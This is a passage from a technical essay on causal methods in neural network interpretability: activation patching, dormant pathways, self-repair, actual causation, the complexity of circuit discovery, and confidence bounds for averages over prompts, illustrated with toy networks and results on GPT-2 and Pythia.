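The OR network, where h1 or h2 alone can switch on the output, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the learned features capture h1 and h3 perfectly but miss h2, so the reconstruction always sets h2 to 0. The output then depends on h1 alone, which turns OR into COPY. Comparing outputs, the most obvious test, doesn't reveal the error because OR and COPY agree on all four inputs. But on the input (1,0), turning off the feature for h1 changes the output to 0 in the reconstructed network and leaves it at 1 in the real one, where h2 is still on.

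The error also acts like a hidden common cause in a medical study. It depends on the same input as the features, so its effects can be mistaken for theirs.

Researchers can fix this by calculating the error e for each input and adding it back after changing a feature. The patched run is then an exact counterfactual for the real network. If they use features at several layers, they have to recalculate the later errors after each change, because those errors depend on earlier activations. Freezing them at their original values would wrongly treat them as exogenous. Adding the error back makes the effect of the patch correct but leaves part of the activation unexplained.

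### What if the training had been different?

All of these questions concern a network that already exists. People also ask whether a model would have refused a prompt if its developers had left certain documents out of the training data. For that question, the unit of analysis is a whole training run, including the initial weights, the order of the documents and every other random choice. The weights are no longer a fixed part of the model's functions, because the intervention changes them.

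In principle, a developer who recorded all of this could train the model again without the documents and get an exact answer. They would have to decide whether later documents should move up to fill the gap, which would change every later training batch. The arithmetic would also have to be reproducible, which is harder in training than in ordinary use. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common program for computing how to adjust the attention weights adds numbers in whatever order the chip's processors finish, so even an identical run can give a different result. One widely used alternative avoids this but needs 40 percent more computation.

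Comparing two finished models takes much less computation. Ravfogel and colleagues treat instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, as an intervention on the weights of Llama 3 8B. They inferred the noise behind the original model's text and reused it to generate what the tuned model would have written. In one sentence, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. This counterfactual is about the tuning as a whole, so it can't show which training examples were responsible for the change.

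To test how a set of training examples affects a model, researchers would need a new training run for each set. With small models they can do many runs and average over random seeds, as a clinical trial averages over patients. They then have to assume that the results hold for large models, which developers may train only once. Comparing models that different companies have released is only an observational study, and it is confounded because models with different training data usually also differ in size, design and much else.

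## Does it matter that the network would never produce the activation we set?

When positivity fails, researchers can't estimate an activation's effect from recordings. They can still measure it by overwriting the activation, but this may put the network in a state that no input produces. In the five small networks, h1 and h2 both copy the input bit a, so they are normally equal. Setting h1 to 1 on the input (0,0) leaves h2 at 0, a combination that never occurs naturally. The output under do(h1 = 1) is still well defined, but it may reveal little about how the network normally works.

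A sixth network, CANCEL, shows why. Its output is 1 when h1 − h2 + h3 is at least 1. Since h1 and h2 are equal on every input, they cancel, and the output is h3, as in IGNORE. Changing a never changes the output. But patching h1 from (1,0) into (0,0) gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 and switches the output on. A researcher who ran only this patch might conclude that the network uses a. Patching h1 and h2 together gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the output stays off. Both results are correct, because the output neuron does respond to h1, but h2 always cancels that effect when the network runs unpatched.

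### How patches leave the natural states

Mixing activations from two inputs easily produces unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric proof. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, and one input produces (r, 0) while another produces (0, r). Combining the first value of one with the second value of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the center. All such mixtures are natural states only if the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The paper also reports tests of three common methods on language models, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder. All three shifted activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

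Many of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no further effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. An unusually large value also makes no difference if later layers use only its sign.

Other shifts switch on parts of the network that are normally silent. In the paper's worked example, a network puts an input in class A if any of three neurons is active, and otherwise in class B. The third neuron computes x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 and replaces negative results with zero. It is silent on all four natural states:

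- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the third neuron to 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network answers "A", as the researcher predicted, but only because of a neuron that no natural state activates. The other B state also switches to A, but through a neuron that class A normally uses. Counting successful switches would not distinguish the two cases.

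Whether this matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer a model's behavior may only need the output to change, but someone who claims to have found the model's own mechanism needs to know that the model uses it on ordinary inputs.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this problem for patches that change an activation only along a single direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction for which the patched outputs match a hypothesis's predictions.

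Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass this test if it is the sum of a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but stays the same on every input. Patching along either one alone does nothing, but patching along their sum changes the output because the variation in the disconnected direction moves the activation along the dormant one.

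Their smallest example is a network with three hidden neurons, whose values on an input x are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly what the network outputs for the input 5, although the patch doesn't change the third neuron, through which x normally reaches the output.

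They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt describes two people, such as Mary and John, going to a store, and ends with an unfinished sentence like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used DAS to search for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order and answer "John". The table compares patches to the MLP and to the residual stream at the same layer. A reduction of 100 percent would remove the model's average preference for the correct name.

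| Patched activation | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model get the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

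Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information across neurons. They point out that the third neuron in the small example, which really carries x, fails the same test. Patching it from 5 into 1 without its disconnected part gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 percent of the effect. They also consider flipping 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find anything, since DAS flipped about 70 percent in the residual stream when they repeated the experiment. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer and three shifts of this size would change it.

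The small example also shows that unnaturalness can't distinguish good patches from misleading ones. The natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), and both patches produce states outside it. The good patch, which copies the third neuron's value from input 5 into the run on input 1, gives (1, 0, 5), about 2.8 from the nearest natural state, (3, 0, 3). The misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer to a natural state, about 2.4 from (2, 0, 2). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that a patch along one direction never moves an activation further than the distance between the two natural states, so it can switch on a dormant pathway without an unusually large change.

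### Testing with planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work through a dormant pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. After each patch, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and see whether the result depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

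Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect patches that worked through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROC scores between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. Scores below 0.5 mean that these patches tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen did better with a test of what happens after the patch. They reran each patched prompt while keeping every later MLP neuron at the final token within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The state h1 =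 1 and h2 = 0 is such a combination, since each value is ordinary by itself. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some models, but no detector worked reliably in all of them.

Methods that search for a successful patch are especially likely to find these pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways visibly affected individual neurons, between 81 and 100 percent of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty didn't help when Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the answer. DAS then succeeded less often, but when the pathways were visible, at least 92 percent of its remaining successes still depended mainly on them.

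Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, for each standard kind of patch, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range, and none of the successful swaps of a whole activation did. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where DAS succeeded 154 times on the verb task after Liu and Chen had blocked its main directions, and 49 of those successes looked suspicious. The low rates are only partly reassuring because the same check detected 80 to 94 percent of the visible planted pathways but at most 2.6 percent of those that kept every neuron within its range.

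### Two readings of "had this activation been different"

Patching follows Pearl's reading of a counterfactual, which keeps the input fixed and cuts the activation off from its causes. One could instead keep the network intact and ask which input would have produced the new value. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops this second reading for structural causal models, and calls it backtracking because it traces the change back to the exogenous variables.

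Their example has three variables, with X = U1, Y = X + U2 and Z = X + Y + U3. Suppose X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so that U1 = 1, U2 = 1 and U3 = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? Under do(Y = 3), X stays at 1 and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking gives several answers, depending on which background conditions change. If U2 had been 2, Z would also have been 3. If U1 had been 2, X would have been 2 and Z would have been 4. If U1 and U2 had both been 1.5, Z would have been 3.5. Choosing between these answers requires a measure of which background conditions are closest to the actual ones.

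In the small networks, the closest input can be the one with the fewest changed bits. The table starts from the input (0,0), on which both networks output 0.

| Network | "Had it been the case that ..." | Output after overwriting | Output on the closest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | h1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COPY | h2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CANCEL | h1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| COPY | h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 | 1 | No such input |

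Backtracking avoids the dormant effect in CANCEL, but in COPY it attributes to h2 a change that comes from a. It gives no result in the last row because the condition contradicts the network's functions.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that backtracking can't reveal causal structure. Its answers depend only on which values each input produces, so they are the same for any two networks with the same activations and outputs on every input. COPY and OR are such a pair, and so are IGNORE and CANCEL. Only unnatural states distinguish the networks in each pair, so researchers can't simply ban such states from their experiments.

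Overwriting an activation shows whether the output depends on it when everything else upstream stays the same. If a chat model refuses a prompt, for example, overwriting shows whether the model would have answered with a certain feature turned off. Backtracking is suited to diagnosis because it shows how the prompt would have had to differ for the feature to be off, and what else in the network would have changed with it.

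### Turning neurons off by changing the input

*The Tangled Web They Weave* applies the second reading by changing the input until chosen neurons switch off, a procedure called coherent counterfactual ablation. Each step makes the smallest change to the input that lowers all their activations at the same rate. The inputs along the way needn't resemble the training data.

The paper applied this to small networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants. Some groups of neurons couldn't be turned off together. In one hand-built network, for instance, on some inputs one neuron's activation is 2 minus another's, so they can't both be zero.

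In the other hand-built network, turning off one neuron changed another in ten cases for each quadrant. Only four of these links followed a real connection from one layer to the next, while two ran within a layer and four ran backward. In 26 of 32 comparisons across both hand-built networks, a standard method for finding circuits kept all the links that followed real connections.

Larger groups of linked neurons were harder to interpret. For each quadrant, the hand-built networks had 13 to 23 single neurons, links and larger groups in total, the trained networks had 24 to 365, and networks with random weights had 7 to 419. In one of the two designs, five of the twelve counts for random networks were higher than the trained network's count for the same quadrant, although the random networks classified about a quarter of the points correctly and the trained ones over 99 percent. The size of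 such a structure is therefore no evidence that training produced it, even though the structure is based only on states the network can reach.

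## How can a component be a cause if removing it changes nothing?

In the small network OR, neurons h1 and h2 both copy the input bit a, and either alone can switch the output on. The table shows the output when a researcher flips one or both neurons. Flipping a neuron means setting it to 0 (removing it) when a is 1, and setting it to 1 when a is 0.

| Input bit | No change | Flip h1 | Flip h2 | Flip both |
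|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is an exact counterfactual, but the first row isn't enough to determine what caused the output. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though only these two neurons can switch the output on. Removing both drops the output to 0, and this isn't the result of an unnatural state, because the network reaches the same state by itself whenever a is 0.

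### Overdetermination and preemption

An outcome is overdetermined if it has several causes that are each enough by themselves. Mueller takes an example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, and by that test neither throw caused the bottle to break.

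Mueller expects redundancy to be common in neural networks, where many neurons act on the next layer at once and some of them do similar things. The activations don't have to be 0 or 1. Suppose neurons A1 and A2 feed a neuron B whose activation levels off near 1:

B = 1 / (1 + e^−(6·A1 + 6·A2 − 3))

With A1 = A2 = 1, B is 0.9999. Removing either neuron alone lowers B only to 0.953, but removing both lowers it to 0.047. If researchers test each neuron against the intact network and discard any whose removal changes B by less than 0.1, they will discard both. If they instead leave each discarded neuron out when they test the next, they will keep the one they test last.

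A related problem, called preemption, arises if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. A network I will call BACKUP would be the equivalent:

h1 = a, h2 = a and not h1, y = h1 or h2

When a is 1, h1 is on and keeps h2 off. Removing h1 switches h2 on, so the output stays at 1. Mueller says that ordinary ablation finds the first cause in such cases and misses only the backup. That is true if the backup makes up for only part of the lost effect, but here h2 makes up for all of it, so ablating single neurons finds neither h1 nor h2.

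When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. The effects of several components often add up, so removing any one of them makes some difference.

### Chains of effects that break

A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

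The same thing can happen along a single path. Suppose A is 1, B = 3 + 2A, and the output is 1 if B is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Removing A lowers B from 5 to 3, and removing B changes the output to 0, but removing A leaves the output at 1 because 3 is still above the threshold.

Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee an effect carries along the chain. A must be able to bring about every value B can take, and every path from A to the output must pass through B. The numerical example violates the first condition, since A can't bring B down to 0. The hiker example violates the second, since a boulder can also kill him directly. Mueller thinks individual neurons will rarely meet both conditions, because many other neurons influence B or bypass it.

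This matters for methods that keep only components with an effect on the final output. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists that included a feature promoting the next item, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller reran the method with the feature's activation as the outcome and found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers, which in turn fed into features for increasing lists. Including every such local effect would make circuits too large to understand, so researchers have to decide how many to keep.

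### Self-repair in language models

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter language model partly made up for the loss of its components. They used 1,209 prompts that required factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at the last token with outputs recorded on 15 other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer adds to that logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect also includes the changes that the replacement causes in later layers.

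They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because losing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. For most layers it was smaller. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs also normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped promoting that answer. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 percent of the variance.

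Earlier researchers had suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues trained their model without dropout, so its backups must have another explanation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later components aren't reacting to damage. In one sense this is true by definition, because an intervention leaves every other function in a structural causal model unchanged. But a component's function could either switch on only when a signal disappears, like h2 in BACKUP, or respond in proportion to the signal all the time.

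Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the core's signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its value from the opposite version of the statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. Within this range, the contribution E of a later component to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

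E = own + γλ

If own = 1 and γ = −3, for example, E is −2 in the unmodified model, so the component works against the correct verdict. When the core's signal is gone, E is 1 and the component supports the correct verdict. E follows the same line throughout, though someone who compared only these two states might think the component had changed to compensate for the lost signal.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted results at doses in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. This is good evidence that the components respond gradually rather than like switches, but only on one task. Ahmad and colleagues selected the components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

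Setting an activation to zero can reverse or strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false version, so the midpoint, 4, carries no signal. On the same scale, setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement is a dose of −2, which takes the activation past the "false" value of 2. On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal.

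Other recent experiments suggest that backups are specific to what they replace, and that some circuits don't have compact backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for components that matter more once others are gone. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, when the heads that normally supply the name were removed, the method separated known backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. When random heads were removed instead, causing similar damage, the AUC was 0.426.

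*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits for recognizing living things from four models, then searched for replacement circuits. The best replacements recovered almost nothing, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

Redundancy can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied two attention heads that help Pythia-14M interpret ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, ablating both did much more damage than ablating either one alone. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

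### Effects that cancel

In experiments, the faithfulness assumption of causal discovery means that if changing one variable never affects another, no causal path connects them. (In research on circuits, "faithfulness" usually has an unrelated meaning, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior.)

The assumption fails when effects cancel, as the effects of h1 and h2 do in CANCEL. McGrath and colleagues give two simpler examples. In both, x copies an input u, and the output is y = x + f.

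- **Erasure:** f = −x. If u is 3, then y = 3 − 3 = 0. Setting x to 0 still gives 0.
- **Self-repair:** f is 0 as long as x equals u, and otherwise equals u. If u is 3, then y = 3 + 0 = 3. Setting x to 0 gives 0 + 3, which is also 3.

In the self-repair example, setting x to 5 would give 5 + 3 = 8, so trying another value would reveal the connection. In the erasure example, no value of x would reveal it unless the researcher also held f fixed.

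The usual defense of faithfulness is less convincing for a trained network. It holds that exact cancellation would require a coincidence between unrelated quantities, but training adjusts all the weights together. The late MLPs that push down the top answer routinely cancel part of the work of earlier layers, and partial cancellation can bring an effect below a researcher's threshold.

But researchers already know a network's wiring, so they rely on faithfulness only if they treat an ablation with no effect as proof that the network doesn't use the ablated component.

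### Which neuron was the actual cause?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should credit an answer to the layer that produced it or to the layers that would have compensated for its loss. They suggest turning to the theory of actual causation, which deals with the causes of particular events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives three conditions for a set of variables X, with values x, to be an actual cause of an outcome:

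1. **AC1:** X had the values x, and the outcome happened.
2. **AC2:** The outcome would not have happened if X had taken some other values while some set W of other variables kept the values they actually had. W can be empty.
3. **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Consider OR with a = 1, where h1, h2 and y are all 1:

1. All the candidate causes and the outcome occurred, so AC1 holds.
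2. Try h1 alone. If it had been 0, h2 would still have been 1, and so would the output. Holding h2 or h3 at its actual value doesn't help, so h1 fails AC2. By the same reasoning, h2 fails too.
3. Try both together. If both had been 0, the output would have been 0, so the pair passes AC2.
4. Neither neuron passes alone, so the pair also meets AC3.

The actual cause is therefore h1 and h2 together, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". When a = 0, each neuron by itself is a cause of the output 0, because switching on either one would have changed the output.

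The definition also distinguishes OR from two networks that give the same outputs:

| Network, with a = 1 | Output after removing h1 | Actual cause of y = 1 among the hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0 | h1 |
| OR | 1 | h1 and h2 together |
| BACKUP | 1 | h1 |

In COPY, removing both neurons also switches the output off, but removing h1 is enough, so AC3 excludes h2. In BACKUP, h2 was actually 0. If we hold h2 at 0 and remove h1, the output becomes 0, so h1 satisfies AC2. This definition therefore counts the component that produced the output as the cause, not its backup. Researchers can apply the same test to a language model by freezing later components at their recorded values before removing an earlier one, much as McGrath and colleagues do when they define the direct effect.

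Which contributions count as causes can depend on a threshold. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only A is. If it takes 50, the two companies together are the cause. A neuron that switches on when its inputs reach a certain total would give the same three results.

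These verdicts depend on the version of the definition. Two earlier versions allow W to take values it didn't actually have. Under those versions, h1 is a cause in OR by itself, because changing it would have changed the output if h2 had been 0. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one.

The choice of variables also matters. Suppose the OR function contains three further neurons, for "only h1 is on", "only h2 is on" and "both are on", and the output is 1 if any of them is on. The network behaves the same as before, but we can now hold "only h2 is on" at its actual value of 0 and remove h1. This switches the output off, so h1 becomes a full cause. A researcher who treats the OR function as a single variable will therefore get a different answer from one who treats its three neurons as separate variables.

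### What removal and restoration show together

Mueller recommends both removing components when they are active and activating them when they aren't. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how the two tests are related. Here removal is noising and restoration is denoising. The difference between the two effects is an interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network:

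removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

The table shows the results for h1. The clean input is (1,1) and the corrupted input is (0,0).

| Network | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BACKUP | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Removal therefore misses h1 in OR, and restoration misses it in AND. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both kinds of error in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Removal gave low scores to the backup heads, and restoration gave near-zero scores to heads that matter only when certain other heads are active.

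The interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly between the two runs, and it tends to be small if the prompts are very similar. When the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two tests ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On a version of the names task with less similar prompts, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was only 0.15.

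Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the two tests to sort connections into types. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both make separate contributions that add up. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary. The two tests need comparable thresholds, or additive connections can be sorted into the wrong group.

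Even together, the tests can miss a cause. In BACKUP, h2 is 0 on both inputs, so swapping its recorded values changes nothing, and h2 looks as irrelevant as it does in COPY. To detect h2's effect in BACKUP, a researcher would have to remove h1 first or set h2 to 1 directly.

A majority vote is harder still. Suppose three neurons each copy a, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are on. When a is 1, removing any one neuron leaves two on, so the output stays 1. When a is 0, switching on one neuron leaves the output at 0. Both effects and the interaction are zero for every neuron, although these neurons alone determine the output. Testing pairs would reveal their role, since removing any two when a is 1 changes the output to 0.

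Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. No set of single-component scores includes these interaction terms. For the pair in OR, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. For the majority vote, the individual effects are 0, the three pairs contribute 1 each, and the full group contributes −2, so the sum is again 1.

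### The cost of searching

A researcher could remove any of the 2ⁿ subsets of a network's n components, so the obstacle is searching through the subsets rather than identifying their effects. A computer could test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but the number of larger groups grows too quickly to test them all.

A better algorithm might avoid most of these tests. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examine how much better algorithms could help for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple feedforward networks. Many of the problems they study are NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but no algorithm can find solutions quickly in every case unless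 P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Problem, for a given input or set of inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most k neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons that, when patched from another input, produce that input's output | NP-complete |
| Check that removing any k or fewer neurons from a chosen group leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete: a counterexample is quick to check, but proving that none exists may not be |
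| Find neurons that reproduce the output by themselves, including at least one that is indispensable to the set | Quick |

The first three problems remain hard even for networks with few layers, and finding approximately the smallest set is hard too. Deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause under Halpern's definition is also hard. It is NP-complete because there are so many possible choices of W.

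These results concern the worst case. Trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think experience with circuit discovery so far suggests otherwise.

The last problem in the table is easy because a researcher can remove neurons in any order until the output changes. In OR with a = 1, removing h3 and then h2 leaves the output on, but removing h1 as well switches it off. The resulting circuit therefore contains only h1, which is indispensable to it. Removing h1 before h2 would leave h2 instead. ACDC similarly removes connections one at a time, and Adolfi and colleagues think it often gives useful results because it is suited to this easier problem. But a researcher can't tell from either result alone that the other neuron would also have been enough.

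Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behavior needs only one connection from each OR gate, so looking for the smallest circuit doesn't help identify the others. Additional tests may not settle which components belong in the circuit either. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass standard tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality and still contain a smaller circuit that passes all three.

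Researchers who already suspect a small group of components can check it thoroughly for redundancy. Ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that the time needed depends mainly on the size of the group, not the size of the network. Their proof applies to a specified input. Finding a small circuit that reproduces the output on every possible input is harder than any problem in the table, because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out failure on every input.

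## What can an average over prompts establish, and does it carry over to other prompts?

Nobody can check every input to a language model, so researchers patch it on a sample of prompts and report an average. Each run gives an exact result for its own prompt, but the average depends on which prompts were sampled, and the prompts people later send to the model may be quite different. Epidemiologists face both problems, and their methods for dealing with them also work for patching.

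### Defining the average

An estimand is the exact quantity that a researcher wants to know. For patching experiments, Asiaee writes it as a population average:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, D could give equal weight to every pair of prompts about landmarks in different cities. If the researcher always patches the same MLP, Π assigns probability 1 to that intervention. Y could be the fraction of the logit difference that the patch restores, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

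Changing Π alone can change the answer substantially. Asiaee trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then made reduced versions that kept only some of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. Each test used two images. For each remaining neuron, with probability p, Asiaee replaced its value on the first image with its value on the second, did the same in the original network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. One reduced network, which kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most, agreed with the original in 99.0 percent of tests when p was 0.1 but in only 68.9 percent when p was 0.5. A claim that the reduced network is "99 percent faithful" therefore means little without the value of p.

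If the score is a ratio, a single prompt can dominate the average. The usual patching score divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, which can be close to zero. An error of 0.5 logits is about 6 percent of a difference of 8 but five times a difference of 0.1. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a prompt on which a circuit's relative error was about 20, although the error was low for most prompts with the same template. They traced such extreme values mainly to small denominators. Capping the score at 1 solves this problem but changes the estimand, because a patch that overshoots then counts the same as one that restores the behavior exactly.

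### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a researcher decides in advance to carry out n independent tests. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average will be within this distance of θ:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. To get within 0.05 of θ, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8

or 738 tests. Halving the distance takes four times as many. The formula assumes nothing about the network, only that the score stays between 0 and 1. With a population as small as the four inputs of the toy networks, the researcher can simply test them all, and there is no sampling error.

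The guarantee holds for one look at the data. Researchers often look after 100 tests and again after 500, then stop when the result seems clear. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss θ, and a researcher who stops at a favorable moment may well stop when it has missed. If the scores vary at all, a researcher who keeps looking forever is certain to see the interval miss θ.

Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each n, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain θ. The simplest version divides the permitted 5 percent among all possible looks, with the nth look getting

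δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6. The researcher can then stop at any time, but the intervals are wider. After 738 tests, the distance is 0.109 rather than 0.05, and reducing it to that takes 4,172 tests.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as possible, so it requires more tests than necessary when the scores hardly vary. Asiaee's other method rules out candidate values for the average by betting against them. For each candidate m, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets before each test on whether the score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. The method therefore rules out any m for which the gambler reaches $20. If every score is 1 and m is 0.9, the largest bet Asiaee allows multiplies the gambler's money by 1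 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 on each test, which takes it past $20 after 62 tests. Asiaee compared the digit network with an exact copy of itself. Showing that the two agreed at least 90 percent of the time took 64 tests with betting and 889 with the Hoeffding sequence.

Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task, restoring the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads from the clean prompt. The table shows how many tests the betting method took to establish that a circuit restored at least 90 or 95 percent of the behavior on average.

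| Circuit | Average recovery | Tests to establish 90% | Tests to establish 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

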